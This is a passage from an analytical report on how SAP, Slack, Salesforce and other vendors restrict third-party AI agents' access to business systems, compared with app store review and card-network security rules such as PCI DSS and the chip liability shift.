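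Prices are less settled. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that SAP's free period for Joule agents, which ends in December, also covers A2A connections, with no cap. As of May, SAP had not disclosed what those connections would cost in 2027.

### The security patch of 9 June

The policy is separate from a security patch, though some coverage treats them as one event. The patch blocks ODP-RFC, an interface that SAP built for internal use and that other companies' tools came to use to copy large amounts of data out of SAP systems. It does not block agents in general. The accounts payable agent, which changes supplier files through ordinary published APIs, would have worked the same way on 10 June, after the patch, as on 8 June.

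A reader of Forrester's article could easily conclude that SAP would start blocking third-party agents on 9 June, because the article lists them first among the policy's restrictions and then says that enforcement begins that day with the patch. Forrester also warned that a manufacturer copying its finance data to Microsoft's analysis software through ODP-RFC would lose the connection that day. But affected customers can suspend the patch until 31 December 2026, after which the block on ODP-RFC becomes permanent. They can also get the same data through OData, a documented web interface that SAP has no current plan to restrict.

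The patch has some effect on agents that work on copies of a company's records, because it blocks one way of making the copies. ODP-RFC was the only SAP interface on the prohibited list in July, though Momm expected SAP to flag more.

### Objections, and how far SAP has moved

Customers objected mainly to the uncertainty. In *New SAP API Policy* (2026), issued two days after the policy, the user group DSAG accepts that SAP has legitimate security concerns but argues that the restrictions seem to go beyond what is technically necessary. DSAG also questioned whether the Hub and SAP's product documentation were clearly part of the contract. If SAP can reclassify an API by editing a web page, a customer can't know whether a project it starts this year will still comply next year. Many members had pilot projects with agents and did not know whether they could put them into operation. DSAG wanted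 the policy to include protection for existing integrations.

Analysts were harsher. In Gartner's *SAP’s API Policy Update Threatens ERP Composability and Third‑Party AI* (2026), dated three days before SAP's official publication date, the research firm told companies to treat any dependence on non-published APIs as high-risk. Forrester listed what SAP had left out:

- any protection for existing integrations
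- a number that defines "large-scale" extraction
- prices for 2027
- a commitment on how quickly SAP will publish the APIs that customers need.

Forrester also argued that SAP was closing its platform from a position of weakness and could have charged for its AI products on their merits. DSAG's earlier survey supports this argument, since it found hardly any of SAP's own AI in production. But Forrester's claim that outside agents could reach SAP data only through Joule agents is out of date, because SAP now also allows the two MCP routes.

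SAP replied that it would talk to customers before restricting them, and that there were no automatic blocks or penalties. It does not expect the policy to affect existing integrations that use APIs for their documented purpose. Customers can also still use code they have written in their own part of the system, as long as they don't use it to get around the controls.

These assurances are more lenient than the policy. Färbinger (2026) wrote in *SAP API Disruption*, a sharply critical article in a magazine for SAP customers, that companies using undocumented interfaces were suddenly in breach of contract. SAP's presenters said that such use was at the customer's own risk and that the policy did not invalidate it retroactively. Färbinger's claim is closer to the policy's wording, which states that customers "must not" use non-published APIs without permission, though the presenters' account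 is closer to current practice. When a participant in the ASUG webinar raised the gap between the strict policy and the milder Q&A that accompanies it, SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework and the Q&A explains how to work within it. SAP therefore remains free to enforce the strict version later, and a customer in a dispute would have to rely on the Q&A.

SAP's policy has changed little. ERP Today describes one added exception, for interfaces that customers build themselves in private clouds or on their own servers. SAP made the bigger concession, on customers' choice of MCP server, in its guidance rather than in the policy.

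### A Salesforce agent in SAP's screens

Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian news report, describes a conference demonstration in autumn 2026 in which a Salesforce agent entered suppliers into SAP on its own. Critics accused Salesforce of breaking SAP's policy. Salesforce answered that the agent had not called the protected interfaces directly, but had used SAP's ordinary user interface, logged in through service accounts, which are meant for programs rather than people. Some experts saw a clear violation of the policy's spirit, while others saw an unregulated grey area.

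SAP's wording leaves it unclear whether the restrictions cover agents that use the screen. Section 2.2.2 restricts "API use", and a person filling in a form would not normally say she was using an API. But clicking a button on a web page often sends requests to an API, so an agent that clicks may make the same calls indirectly. SAP could also rely on the ban on circumvention, but whether it applies depends on whether using the screen counts as getting round an API control or as using a part of the product that the control never covered. SAP could settle the matter by adding a sentence about agents that use the screen.

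Giving an agent its own service account matters more for safety than whether it works through the screen, because the agent then doesn't need to borrow a clerk's login. SAP would achieve more by requiring a separate account for every agent, however it connects, than by restricting APIs alone. The demonstration, which one of the largest software companies gave on a conference stage, also shows that agents can bypass an API rule even when their makers are neither careless nor malicious.

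### Slack's limits on copying

Slack changed its API terms on 29 May 2025, a year before SAP did. According to the National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), the new terms ban bulk export, lasting copies or indexes of messages, and use of the data in large language models. In *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025), Slack offered developers two replacements, an MCP server and a search API, that let AI tools look up messages when they need them. Both can supply messages to language models, so in practice the terms restrict how a model gets the data more than whether it gets any.

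Slack also limited how fast some apps can read messages. A commercial app distributed outside Slack's marketplace may fetch 15 messages per request and make one request a minute. At that rate, it can copy 21,600 messages a day, so an archive of 10 million would take about 463 days. Apps in the marketplace, which Slack reviews before listing, keep their higher limits.

Safety is a good reason for these rules. The vendor can't see what happens to a copy of the messages, and the copy may still contain a message that its author has deleted or that an employee no longer has permission to read. A live search can apply current permissions. The rules also hurt Salesforce's competitors. Glean, whose product searches across all of a company's applications, used to index customers' Slack messages. It told customers that access one query at a time would limit them to the quality of Slack's own search.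 The rules may make a company's data safer, but they also make it harder to find a pattern across five years of messages.

The National Law Review also warned that companies with internal language models built on Slack archives would have to redesign them, which seems too broad. Slack said in its announcement that customers' internal apps faced no restrictions, and it stressed in a later revision that the section on distribution applies only to apps offered outside the developer's organisation. The revision also added language on temporary caching and legally required storage.

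### Salesforce's registration and fees

According to Salesforce's *Create an External Client App*, an administrator must register an MCP client, the program through which an agent connects, before it can reach the company's Salesforce system. Registration identifies the program, but several agents might use the same one.

The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported in October 2026 that Salesforce also planned to make companies register outside AI agents as soon as November, as a step toward charging for their use. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* reported on 3 December 2026 that Salesforce's pricing now distinguishes agents for business users from enterprise agents, which are more autonomous. Enterprise agents will use up Flex Credits, Salesforce's prepaid units, when they work through its MCP server.

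Salesforce had been preparing for months to charge for use by outside programs. In June, its *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) listed two kinds of such use, changing or reading a record and starting an automated process, with the price still to be announced. The edition dated 31 August replaced them with a single item, "Headless Platform Interaction", again without a price. Five days earlier, Salesforce had advertised access for any agent "without complicated and costly integrations".

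Before the change, Salesforce customers on the Enterprise edition or above paid nothing extra to connect over MCP, according to Redress Compliance's *Salesforce Headless 360 and the January 2027 Renewal Window* (2026). Redress advises companies that buy from Salesforce, so it has a reason to stress the risks, but it gives specific prices. Reading or updating a record counted toward the customer's daily allowance of API requests. If an outside agent triggered one of Salesforce's native agent actions, the customer paid 20 credits, or 10 cents at the list price of $500 per 100,000 credits. Redress Compliance adds that the user or service account behind each call needs a Salesforce licence.

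The new charges therefore depend on how many credits Salesforce bills per request, which the August rate card still did not list. At 20 credits, an agent that made 1,000 requests a day would cost $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. At 2 credits, it would cost a tenth of that.

A register of outside agents is close to what the safety proposal calls for, even if Salesforce builds it for billing. To charge per request, Salesforce would need to identify each agent and count its requests, and the same records could help investigators after a theft. But charging per request creates bad incentives. An agent that checks a customer's history before changing a contract makes more requests, and so costs more, than one that doesn't check. Companies might also run agents through employees' logins to avoid the charge, or describe an autonomous agent as a business user's assistant.

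Redress reports that when a customer runs out of credits, metered operations fail or slow down until the customer buys more. An agent might then stop halfway through a task, after changing a contract but before updating the order that depends on it.

### Workday, ServiceNow and the rules compared

Neither Workday nor ServiceNow appears to have published a general rule for outside agents like SAP's. Workday builds its restrictions into the product. For example, it makes two permission checks when an agent acts for an employee. ServiceNow's *Model Context Protocol connectors* describes a private registry where a customer's agents can find approved MCP servers. The registry helps control where agents on ServiceNow's platform connect, but it sets no conditions for outside agents connecting to the platform. Majumdar points out that personnel and service-desk platforms commonly limit how many requests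 a user or program can make. These limits protect the system from any heavy user, so they are poor precedents for a rule that singles out agents.

SAP's agent clause is the hardest rule to classify because it can both block insecure connections to the ledger and steer customers toward SAP's products. In the table, "main" marks the purpose that best explains a rule's design, and "partly" marks another effect.

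| Rule | Status and price in early December 2026 | Safety | System stability | Customer data | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow: registry of approved MCP servers | Available to customers | Main | – | Partly | – |
| Salesforce: registration of programs that connect over MCP | In force; each account needs a licence | Main | – | Partly | – |
| SAP: agents only by endorsed routes | In force; A2A free until the end of December | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
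| SAP: rate limits and throttling | In force | – | Main | – | – |
| SAP: block on ODP-RFC | Patch released 9 June; opt-out ends 31 December | – | Main | Partly | Partly |
| Slack: no bulk export or lasting copies by third-party apps | In force since 2025, with later clarifications | Partly | – | Main | Partly |
| Slack: 15 messages a minute for commercial apps outside its marketplace | Announced May 2025 | – | Partly | Main | Partly |
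| SAP: no API use for competitive analysis | In force | – | – | – | Main |
| Salesforce: registration of outside agents | Planned for as early as November 2026 | Partly | – | – | Main |
| Salesforce: credits for more autonomous outside agents | In the pricing model; the August rate card gave no price | – | Partly | – | Main |

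## What do app stores show about safety rules set by a private platform?

Like SAP's rule for agents, the rules of the app stores that Apple and Google opened in 2008 serve both safety and revenue. Researchers have had years to check how well those rules work. Apple and Google reject or remove huge numbers of apps, but their reviewers also miss many bad ones, and the privacy information that developers supply is often wrong. An American court has found that Apple used privacy and security as a pretext for rules that protected its commission.

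### How a phone controls an app

A developer must first open an account and prove their identity. In 2025 Apple refused more than 138,000 developer enrolments and closed 193,000 accounts over fraud concerns, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Google verifies developers on Google Play and planned to open verification in 2026 to all Android developers, including those who publish elsewhere.

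The developer then signs the app, which means attaching a cryptographic mark that the phone can check. If someone alters the program afterward, the signature no longer matches and the phone will not install it. On the iPhone, Apple issues the certificate behind the signature and can withdraw it. A signature also shows who published the program, but a fraudster can sign a harmful program too.

Apple uses human reviewers and machine learning to review apps. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and repeats checks after publication. Developers have to submit updates for review as well as new apps.

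Once an app is installed, the phone's operating system keeps it in a closed-off area called a sandbox. The app must request access to the camera, the user's location or the contact list, and the operating system blocks that access unless the user has agreed.

Removing a harmful app from the store stops new downloads but leaves the copies already on people's phones. Remote revocation prevents those copies from opening. Apple reported in May 2026 that it had stopped 2.9 million attempts in a month to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside its store and approved marketplaces. Google's equivalent, Play Protect, scans apps from any source and can warn the user or block the app.

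A reviewer predicts how an app will behave, while a permission limits what the app can do as it runs, even if the prediction was wrong. A torch app that fools the reviewer still can't read the user's location without permission. But a messaging app with a good reason to read the contact list can also upload it to an advertiser, and the operating system can't detect which purpose a request serves. The ledger vendor likewise can't detect the purpose of a request from an agent that has a valid token.

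### What the stores report

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives the most complete official figures.

| App Store in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 | 23% of submissions |
| Submissions approved after a rejection | 387,087 | |
| Apps removed | 166,899 | |
| Appeals against removal | 26,305 | |
| Apps restored on appeal | 423 | 1.6% of appeals |
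| Developer accounts terminated | 193,035 | |
| Appeals against termination | 10,127 | |
| Accounts restored | 499 | 4.9% of appeals |

Most rejections have little to do with danger. Apple cited the "Performance" section of its guidelines, which covers problems such as crashes and unfinished apps, 1,354,418 times, and the "Safety" section 151,159 times. It counts privacy separately, and rejected more than 443,000 submissions for privacy reasons. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. Governments demanded another 2,045 removals, including 1,213 demanded by Russia.

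Few appeals succeed, and Apple says this is because most of the apps were illegal or fraudulent. That may well be true, but Apple could also be reluctant to reverse its decisions, and the figures fit either explanation.

Google publishes less. It blocked more than 1.75 million apps from Google Play in 2025, banned more than 80,000 developer accounts and stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. Without totals for submissions and appeals, nobody can calculate a rejection rate or an error rate. Both companies count only what they caught, so evidence of what they missed has to come from other sources.

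### What reviewers miss

Some developers follow the rules only until their app is in the store. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (2021) describes "HTML container" apps, which mostly just display content loaded from the internet, so a developer can show reviewers one thing and users another without changing the app. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for this kind of bait-and-switch, including puzzles and calculators that later became tools for financial fraud. *Detecting and Characterising Mobile App Metamorphosis in Google Play Store* (2024) examines the related problem of apps that become something quite different after publication.

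The study of removed iPhone apps used daily snapshots of the store over a year and a half and covered more than a million removals. According to the summary in *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025), about 5% of the removed apps had once ranked in the top 1,500, and more than 73% of the developers who lost an app eventually lost all of them. Stores also clear out old apps, so not every removal reflects a failure of review. Still, the figure for developers suggests that checks on developers' identities deserve at least as much effort as checks on individual apps.

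Harmful apps can also reach many people before anyone notices. *Careful About What App Promotion Ads Recommend!* (2024) traced malware on Google Play by following ads in which apps promote other apps. One app that resembled known malware had more than 13 million downloads before its removal. The researchers also found apps that scanners flagged as malware or unwanted software only months after first examining them. The researchers followed ads from suspicious apps, so their sample can't be used to estimate what share of the whole store is harmful.

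The Chrome Web Store, Google's store for browser extensions, has a similar delay. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) measured how long rule-breaking extensions stayed in the store after Google had vetted them. It found that 59% lasted more than a year and 23 lasted more than a decade. None of these studies can measure the share of harmful submissions that review stops, which is the figure a regulator would most want, because that requires knowing about every harmful submission.

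### Labels that developers write themselves

Both stores also require developers to declare what data an app collects and why. These privacy labels are easy to compare with an app's actual behaviour. *Lalaine* (2022) was the first systematic study to make this comparison for the iPhone, and *AVP-Inspect* (2026) extended the method to Apple's Vision Pro headset. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) and *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) are two other studies.

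| Reported in | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lalaine* | 5,102 iPhone apps | Code and data flows | 67% of labels didn't match the app's behaviour |
| *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* | 1,687 iPhone apps | Network traffic | 16% of apps sent data they hadn't declared |
| *Honesty is the Best Policy* | 1,759 iPhone apps | Code and network traffic | Of the apps that claimed to collect nothing, 80% contained a tracker library |
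| *AVP-Inspect* | 247 headset apps that sent traffic | Automated use and network traffic | 188 apps, or 76%, had at least one privacy violation |

The results vary because the studies counted different things. *Lalaine* also checked the stated purpose of data collection, so an app could fail by declaring the right data but the wrong purpose. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since an app can contain a tracker library without using it. Even in the lowest result, about one app in six sent undeclared data.

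Some of this is probably confusion rather than deceit. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) reviews research showing that the same app's labels often differed between the two stores, and that developers on Google Play declared too much as well as too little. Still, a company shouldn't rely on an agent registry in which developers describe their own agents' data use. A ledger vendor can do better than Apple because every official request for a record passes through its software. If a developer declares that an agent reads only invoices, the vendor can compare that with the log and block a request for salaries.

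### Epic v. Apple

Apple's standard commission in the United States is 30% on digital purchases inside apps. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued, and in 2021 a court ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links to other ways of paying. Apple allowed links in January 2024 but charged 27% on purchases made within seven days of a user tapping one.

On a $100 purchase, a developer using Apple's payment system kept $70. If the app linked to an outside payment page instead, the developer kept $73 but had to pay for card processing, which Apple knew would cost more than $3. Linking therefore left the developer with less money, and the trial court found no evidence that any developer had chosen to pay the new commission.

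In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a finding that Apple was in contempt of the 2021 order. According to the opinion, which Apple (2026) attached to a request to the Supreme Court, Apple's staff chose the phrase "external website" for the warning users saw before leaving an app because it "sounds scary". Apple required no such warning from apps that sold physical goods. It also banned links that logged users in automatically, calling them dangerous, but let developers use them for other purposes. Apple argued that its restrictions protected privacy and security, but the trial court found this to be a pretext, and the Ninth Circuit saw no clear error in that finding.

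These inconsistencies suggest that a good test of a platform's safety rules is whether it also applies them where it has no commission to protect. A ledger vendor that holds an outside agent's large payments for approval should hold its native agents' payments too. The 27% commission also shows that a price can work as a ban. If Salesforce charges outside agents enough per request, customers will stop using them even though the rules still allow them.

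The Ninth Circuit thought a permanent ban on commissions went too far. It suggested that Apple could recover the necessary costs of handling links and some payment for its intellectual property, but nothing for the security and privacy features it offers for those links. Apple can charge nothing until the trial court approves a rate. In August 2026 Apple proposed 15% for standard apps, 10% for subscription renewals and certain partner programmes, and 5% for small businesses, according to MLex's *Apple proposes 5% to 15% commissions on US linked-out app purchases* (2026). Apple pointed out that Google Play's standard rate for linked purchases is 20% and that Epic had agreed to it, according to 9to5Mac. Epic argues that Apple's own numbers support 0%, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). The two sides were still fighting over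 documents in late November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple hands Epic less than 1% of required documents* (2026).

The Supreme Court has agreed to hear Apple's appeal on the single question of whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order whose text doesn't mention the conduct. A win for Apple could therefore overturn the contempt finding without showing that the security reasons were genuine. The Court's docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), sets argument for 11 January 2027.

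### A privacy rule that also drew fines

App Tracking Transparency is a harder case because it gives users something they want. Since 2021, an iPhone app has had to ask permission before tracking its user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the operating system withholds the phone's advertising identifier. Apple also forbids tracking by other means, but it relies on developers to obey that part of the rule.

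France's competition authority fined Apple 150 million euros over App Tracking Transparency in March 2025, and Italy's fined it about 98 million euros that December. Both objected to how Apple protected privacy, not to the goal itself. Apple's prompt didn't satisfy European privacy law, so developers had to ask users for consent a second time. Apple's own advertising didn't require the prompt, because Apple defined tracking as combining data from different companies.

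*Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) found that Apple used sensitive search queries to choose the advertisements in its store's search results. The researchers had to run most of their tests on an older version of the iPhone's software, but they report that the practice continues in the latest version. A private platform can set a useful privacy rule and still limit the rule's scope to suit its business.

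### Notarisation, or safety without the shop

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, required Apple to allow other app marketplaces on iPhones in the EU from March 2024. The Act still permits security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Apple responded with notarisation, a basic review that every app must pass even if Apple doesn't sell it. Apple checks that the app works and poses no serious threat, and leaves matters such as taste and business model to the marketplace.

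New terms that took effect on 1 October make the separation clearer. Apple (2026) says they resolve its disagreements with the European Commission over business terms and alternative distribution.

| Where an EU developer sells, and how the user pays | Standard commission | Reduced commission |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, through Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
| App Store, through another payment system in the app | 20% | 10% |
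| App Store, through a link to a website | 15% | 10% |
| Another marketplace or the web | 5% | – |

Apple might earn 26 euros or 5 euros on a 100-euro purchase, depending on the route the developer chooses, but the app must pass the basic security check either way. The check is not fully separate from Apple's commercial interests, since Apple still performs it and still takes 5% on the cheaper route. Apple also decides who may run a marketplace or distribute apps from a website, although a company can now qualify in several ways, such as by completing a financial audit. Apple warns that a bad actor on the web could harm users for a long time because nobody supervises the apps there as Apple does in its store. The concern is reasonable, but Apple gives no figures comparing harm from notarised apps with harm from apps in its store.

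A ledger vendor could follow the same model by requiring all agents to pass the same security check, at a price that covers its cost, and selling its own agents and integration software separately. SAP does something closer to the opposite by including its MCP Gateway only in the higher editions of a product.

### Reviews of business apps

The nearest equivalent in business software is the security review for AppExchange, Salesforce's marketplace for add-on products. Under Salesforce's *ISVforce Guide*, a developer must scan its code and test every external endpoint, meaning any address outside Salesforce that the product relies on. Salesforce then verifies the submission, queues it, tests it and sends the developer the result, according to its *How the AppExchange Security Review Works*. If testers find security flaws, the developer gets a report and can submit a corrected version.

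Salesforce has reserved the right to re-review listed products periodically, but this doesn't commit it to doing so on fixed dates. Even a product that passes every test in its review can become dangerous if someone later breaks into the company that runs it. Thieves took Drift's tokens from its developer's own systems while Drift was on Salesforce's marketplace.

Microsoft offers several levels of assurance for apps that connect to Microsoft 365:

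- Publisher verification confirms that the organisation behind an app is authentic.
- Publisher attestation is a questionnaire that developers answer about their own security. It lapses after a year unless they renew it.
- Microsoft 365 Certification adds an audit and a penetration test, in which testers attack the app to find weaknesses. Developers have to resubmit their evidence every year.

Microsoft's app certification draws on established standards for security and payment data, but Microsoft's analysts work largely from documents, configuration files and screenshots that the developer provides. The certification covers products including Teams, Outlook and SharePoint. Microsoft's list of covered products doesn't include Dynamics 365, which holds customers' ledgers.

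Customers may also struggle to find out what an app can do. *Lost in Permissions* (2026), the first systematic measurement of this ecosystem, found that only 1,069 of its thousands of third-party apps showed both a description and a list of permissions. Apps with more access than they needed were common. *Beyond the Scope* (2025) cites earlier studies that found apps in workplace chat systems such as Slack and Teams could take over other apps or read messages from channels they hadn't been invited to. Even if an app is certified, an administrator who can't see its permissions has little basis for approving it.

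### An approved agent can change overnight

An app store approves a particular file, which is identified by its signature. A developer who changes the file has to submit an update, and Apple rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the model it calls and the text it reads, and any of these can change while its program stays the same.

Suppose SAP tests the manufacturer's accounts payable agent on 1,000 sample invoices and finds no wrong payments. Even if nothing changes, the agent's error rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean one or two wrong payments a week if it makes 500 payments a week. If the model's developer then releases a new version, or the manufacturer tells the agent to clear overdue invoices faster, the test result may no longer apply. And if the sample contained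 only ordinary invoices, the test didn't show how the agent would respond to a forged email.

Container apps already cause this problem in app stores because their content can change without a new review. The behaviour of almost every agent can also change without a new review, even when no one intends to deceive the reviewer.

Permissions and revocation carry over better because they don't depend on the agent's model, but they are harder for a ledger vendor to enforce than for a phone maker. A phone's operating system runs the app, so it can tell which app is requesting the contact list. A ledger vendor can identify the requester this way only with native agents.

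A review could still check what stays fairly stable about an agent, such as its developer, how it stores its tokens and whether an administrator can shut it off separately. A vendor could also require the developer to report each change of model or instructions and rerun a standard set of tests that includes forged emails. An annual check like Microsoft's would be too infrequent for an agent whose model changes every few months.

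## What do payment networks show about safety rules set by private firms?

Visa and Mastercard get millions of shops to follow their security rules through contracts with banks and by deciding who pays when something goes wrong. Unlike Apple, which reviews every app itself, they don't deal with most shops directly. Their method has worked well against counterfeit cards but less well for keeping card data secure. Networks and banks have also used these contracts to cut off payments for lawful speech and entertainment.

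### A chain of contracts

A card payment involves two banks. The issuer gave the customer the card, and the acquirer handles payments for the merchant. Visa's rulebook governs only the banks, and Visa refers merchants to their agreement with the acquirer for further requirements.

Visa (2024) prescribes much of that agreement in its standards for acquirers. The merchant has to follow Visa's rules, cooperate with any investigation under way when it signs and accept that Visa can limit or end the agreement. The acquirer is liable for what its merchants do. If the acquirer drops a merchant for cause, the merchant goes on a list of terminated merchants, which makes it hard for the merchant to find another bank.

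Penalties pass down the same chain. After thieves broke into the payment systems of Genesco, an American shoe retailer, in 2010, Visa charged two banks about $13.3 million. The banks recovered the money from Genesco under their agreements, and Genesco then sued Visa to get it back.

A software vendor could build a similar chain. SAP would bind the manufacturer, and the manufacturer would bind the developer of its accounts payable agent. If the agent broke SAP's rules, SAP would hold the manufacturer responsible, and the manufacturer would try to recover its costs from the developer.

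The manufacturer would be a weaker enforcer than an acquiring bank, though. The bank earns fees from its merchants and employs people to vet them, while the manufacturer only wants its invoices paid. The manufacturer also has little bargaining power if the developer is Microsoft. And SAP would hesitate to fine a company that pays it for software, whereas a bank must accept Visa's terms to handle Visa payments.

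### One standard for card data

The card networks once ran separate security programmes, such as Visa's Cardholder Information Security Program and Mastercard's Site Data Protection, so a shop that took both cards had to satisfy both programmes. In December 2004 the networks agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Two years later American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which has written the standard since. Its twelve main requirements include restricting access to card numbers, logging who looks at them and encrypting them when they are sent over public networks.

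The council leaves enforcement to the networks, and each one enforces the standard through its own contracts. Vendors of business software could likewise share one standard and each enforce it themselves, so a developer wouldn't have to meet one set of agent rules for SAP and another for Salesforce.

Anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data has to comply, but the proof required depends on size. A large merchant normally needs a yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor whom the council has qualified. Smaller merchants mostly fill in a questionnaire about themselves. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) also scales the charges for failing to report or investigate a breach properly:

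| Merchant's transactions a year | Level | Usual proof of compliance | Visa's charge per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 million | 1 | Yearly assessment and report | Up to $100,000 |
| 1 to 6 million | 2 | Questionnaire | Up to $100,000 |
| 500,000 to 1 million | 3 | Questionnaire | $25,000 |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 3 | Questionnaire | $10,000 |
| Up to 100,000 | 3 | Questionnaire | $5,000 |

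Visa can raise the charge for a level 3 merchant to $100,000 if the facts warrant it. Under the rules behind these charges, a firm that suspects a breach has three days to report it. If Visa demands a forensic investigation, the firm has five business days to hire an approved investigator. An investigation of a large merchant that is still open after four months can cost another $10,000 a month.

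These sums are small compared with the cost of a breach. Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor that lost data on about 130 million cards in 2008, agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards and about $41 million to those that had issued Mastercards. Target, a retail chain, agreed in 2015 to pay up to $67 million to Visa issuers over a 2013 breach. Issuers have a claim because they pay for the fraud and for replacing the cards.

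A merchant chooses and pays its own assessor, so the assessor has the same reason to be lenient as Van Loo's auditor. Visa is stricter after a breach: it rejects any forensic investigator who has worked for the breached firm in the past three years, and it requires the investigator to send the findings directly to Visa. A ledger vendor that wanted outside checks on agents could apply the same rules from the beginning.

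### Are compliant firms safer?

Pressure on the banks got large merchants assessed quickly. Visa reported that the share of the largest American merchants that had shown they complied rose from about 12% in early 2006 to 77% by the end of 2007. During that period, it announced that it would fine acquirers up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed the deadline.

Staying compliant proved much harder. The *Payment Security Report* from Verizon, a telecoms company that also assesses and investigates card security, tracks how many organisations still met every requirement at an interim check. The share rose from 11.1% in 2012 to 55.4% in 2016, then fell to 27.9% in 2019 and recovered to 43.4% in 2020. The sample was mostly large organisations and changed from year to year, which may explain some of the variation. Even in the best of these years, about 45% had let something lapse,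 though some of these lapses were probably minor, since missing one control out of hundreds is enough to fail.

Verizon also reported in 2017 that, of the firms whose card breaches it had investigated, none was fully compliant when it was breached. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it looks, because investigators who know that thieves got in will search for a gap, and they are likely to find one among hundreds of detailed controls. Verizon also sells compliance assessments, so it has an interest in the finding. A better test would follow compliant and non-compliant firms of similar size and count the breaches in each group.

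Certification has not reliably shown that a firm was secure either. Assessors had certified both Heartland and Target before their breaches, and Target's certificate was only a couple of months old. Visa later removed Heartland from its list of compliant firms and maintained that no firm had ever been compliant when it was breached. By that reasoning, every breach is attributed to the firm's failure to comply, so no breach can be evidence that the standard is inadequate.

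PCI DSS probably makes card theft harder, since thieves can't steal stored card numbers from a shop that no longer keeps them. But the evidence that particular controls work is stronger than the evidence that certification does. For agents, this is a reason to prefer requirements that the ledger can check on every request, such as a separate login for each agent, to a yearly report.

### The chip-card liability shift

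The networks took a more direct approach to counterfeit cards. A magnetic stripe gives the terminal the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes a copy useless. But the chip helps only if the shop has a terminal that can read it, and American shops had little reason to buy one because the bank that issued the card usually paid for counterfeit fraud.

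On 1 October 2015 the networks began holding shops without chip terminals responsible for counterfeit fraud that the terminals would have prevented, though no rule required shops to buy them.

Suppose a thief copies the magnetic stripe on a customer's chip card and uses the copy to buy a $500 television. The shop has an old terminal that reads only stripes.

1. The customer sees the purchase on her statement and disputes it. Her bank refunds the $500, both before and after the change.
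2. Before October 2015, the matter usually ended there. The issuer lost $500, and the shop had lost a television but kept the payment for it.
3. After the change, the issuer demands the $500 back from the acquirer, because the card had a chip and the terminal couldn't read it. This is called a chargeback.
4. The acquirer takes the $500 from the shop, usually with a fee. The shop has now lost both the television and the payment.

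| Customer's real card | Shop's terminal | Who lost the $500 before | Who loses it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Stripe only | Issuer | Shop, through its acquirer |
| Chip | Chip | Issuer | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Chip | Issuer | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer | Issuer |

The change affected only one of the four combinations, but it gave both sides a reason to upgrade. An issuer that didn't put chips on its cards kept paying for counterfeits, and a shop that didn't replace its terminal started paying for them. If a new terminal costs $300, preventing one such purchase more than pays for it.

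Shops responded quickly. Visa counted about 392,000 American locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than 3.1 million in December 2018. Counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded fell by 76% over roughly the same period. That figure excludes shops that had not upgraded, where counterfeiters could still use copied magnetic stripes.

Much of the fraud moved online, where nobody inserts a card into a terminal. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) gives these estimates:

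| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | –$0.77 billion |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +$1.17 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +$0.40 billion |

Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip didn't cause the whole increase. The total still rose in the first full year after the change. If ledger vendors secured their APIs but left the screen route open, attackers would have a similar reason to switch to employees' logins.

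The deadline was also unfair to some shops. B&R Supermarket, a Florida grocery company, sued the networks in 2016, complaining that it had installed chip terminals but still had to pay for fraud because nobody had certified them yet. Petrol stations, whose pumps are expensive to replace, got extensions until April 2021. A vendor that wants to hold customers responsible for unidentified agents should first make sure its identification system works and customers can get it in time.

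### Payments for lawful speech and entertainment

The same contracts allow a network or bank to end payments for reasons other than fraud. Visa's standards for acquirers require every merchant agreement to let the bank cut off a merchant for activity that may harm "the goodwill of the Visa payment system", which can include legal activity.

In late 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing leaked American diplomatic cables, and Senator Joe Lieberman publicly urged companies to stop serving it. PayPal closed WikiLeaks' account under a policy against encouraging illegal activity, and Mastercard cited a similar rule. Visa suspended payments while it looked into whether WikiLeaks had broken its rules. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of anything, and the US Treasury said in January 2011 that it lacked the evidence to put the group on a sanctions list. The only effective recourse was a lawsuit in Iceland.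 DataCell, which collected donations for WikiLeaks, sued Visa's local partner, Valitor, for breach of contract and won in Iceland's Supreme Court in April 2013, more than two years after the payments stopped.

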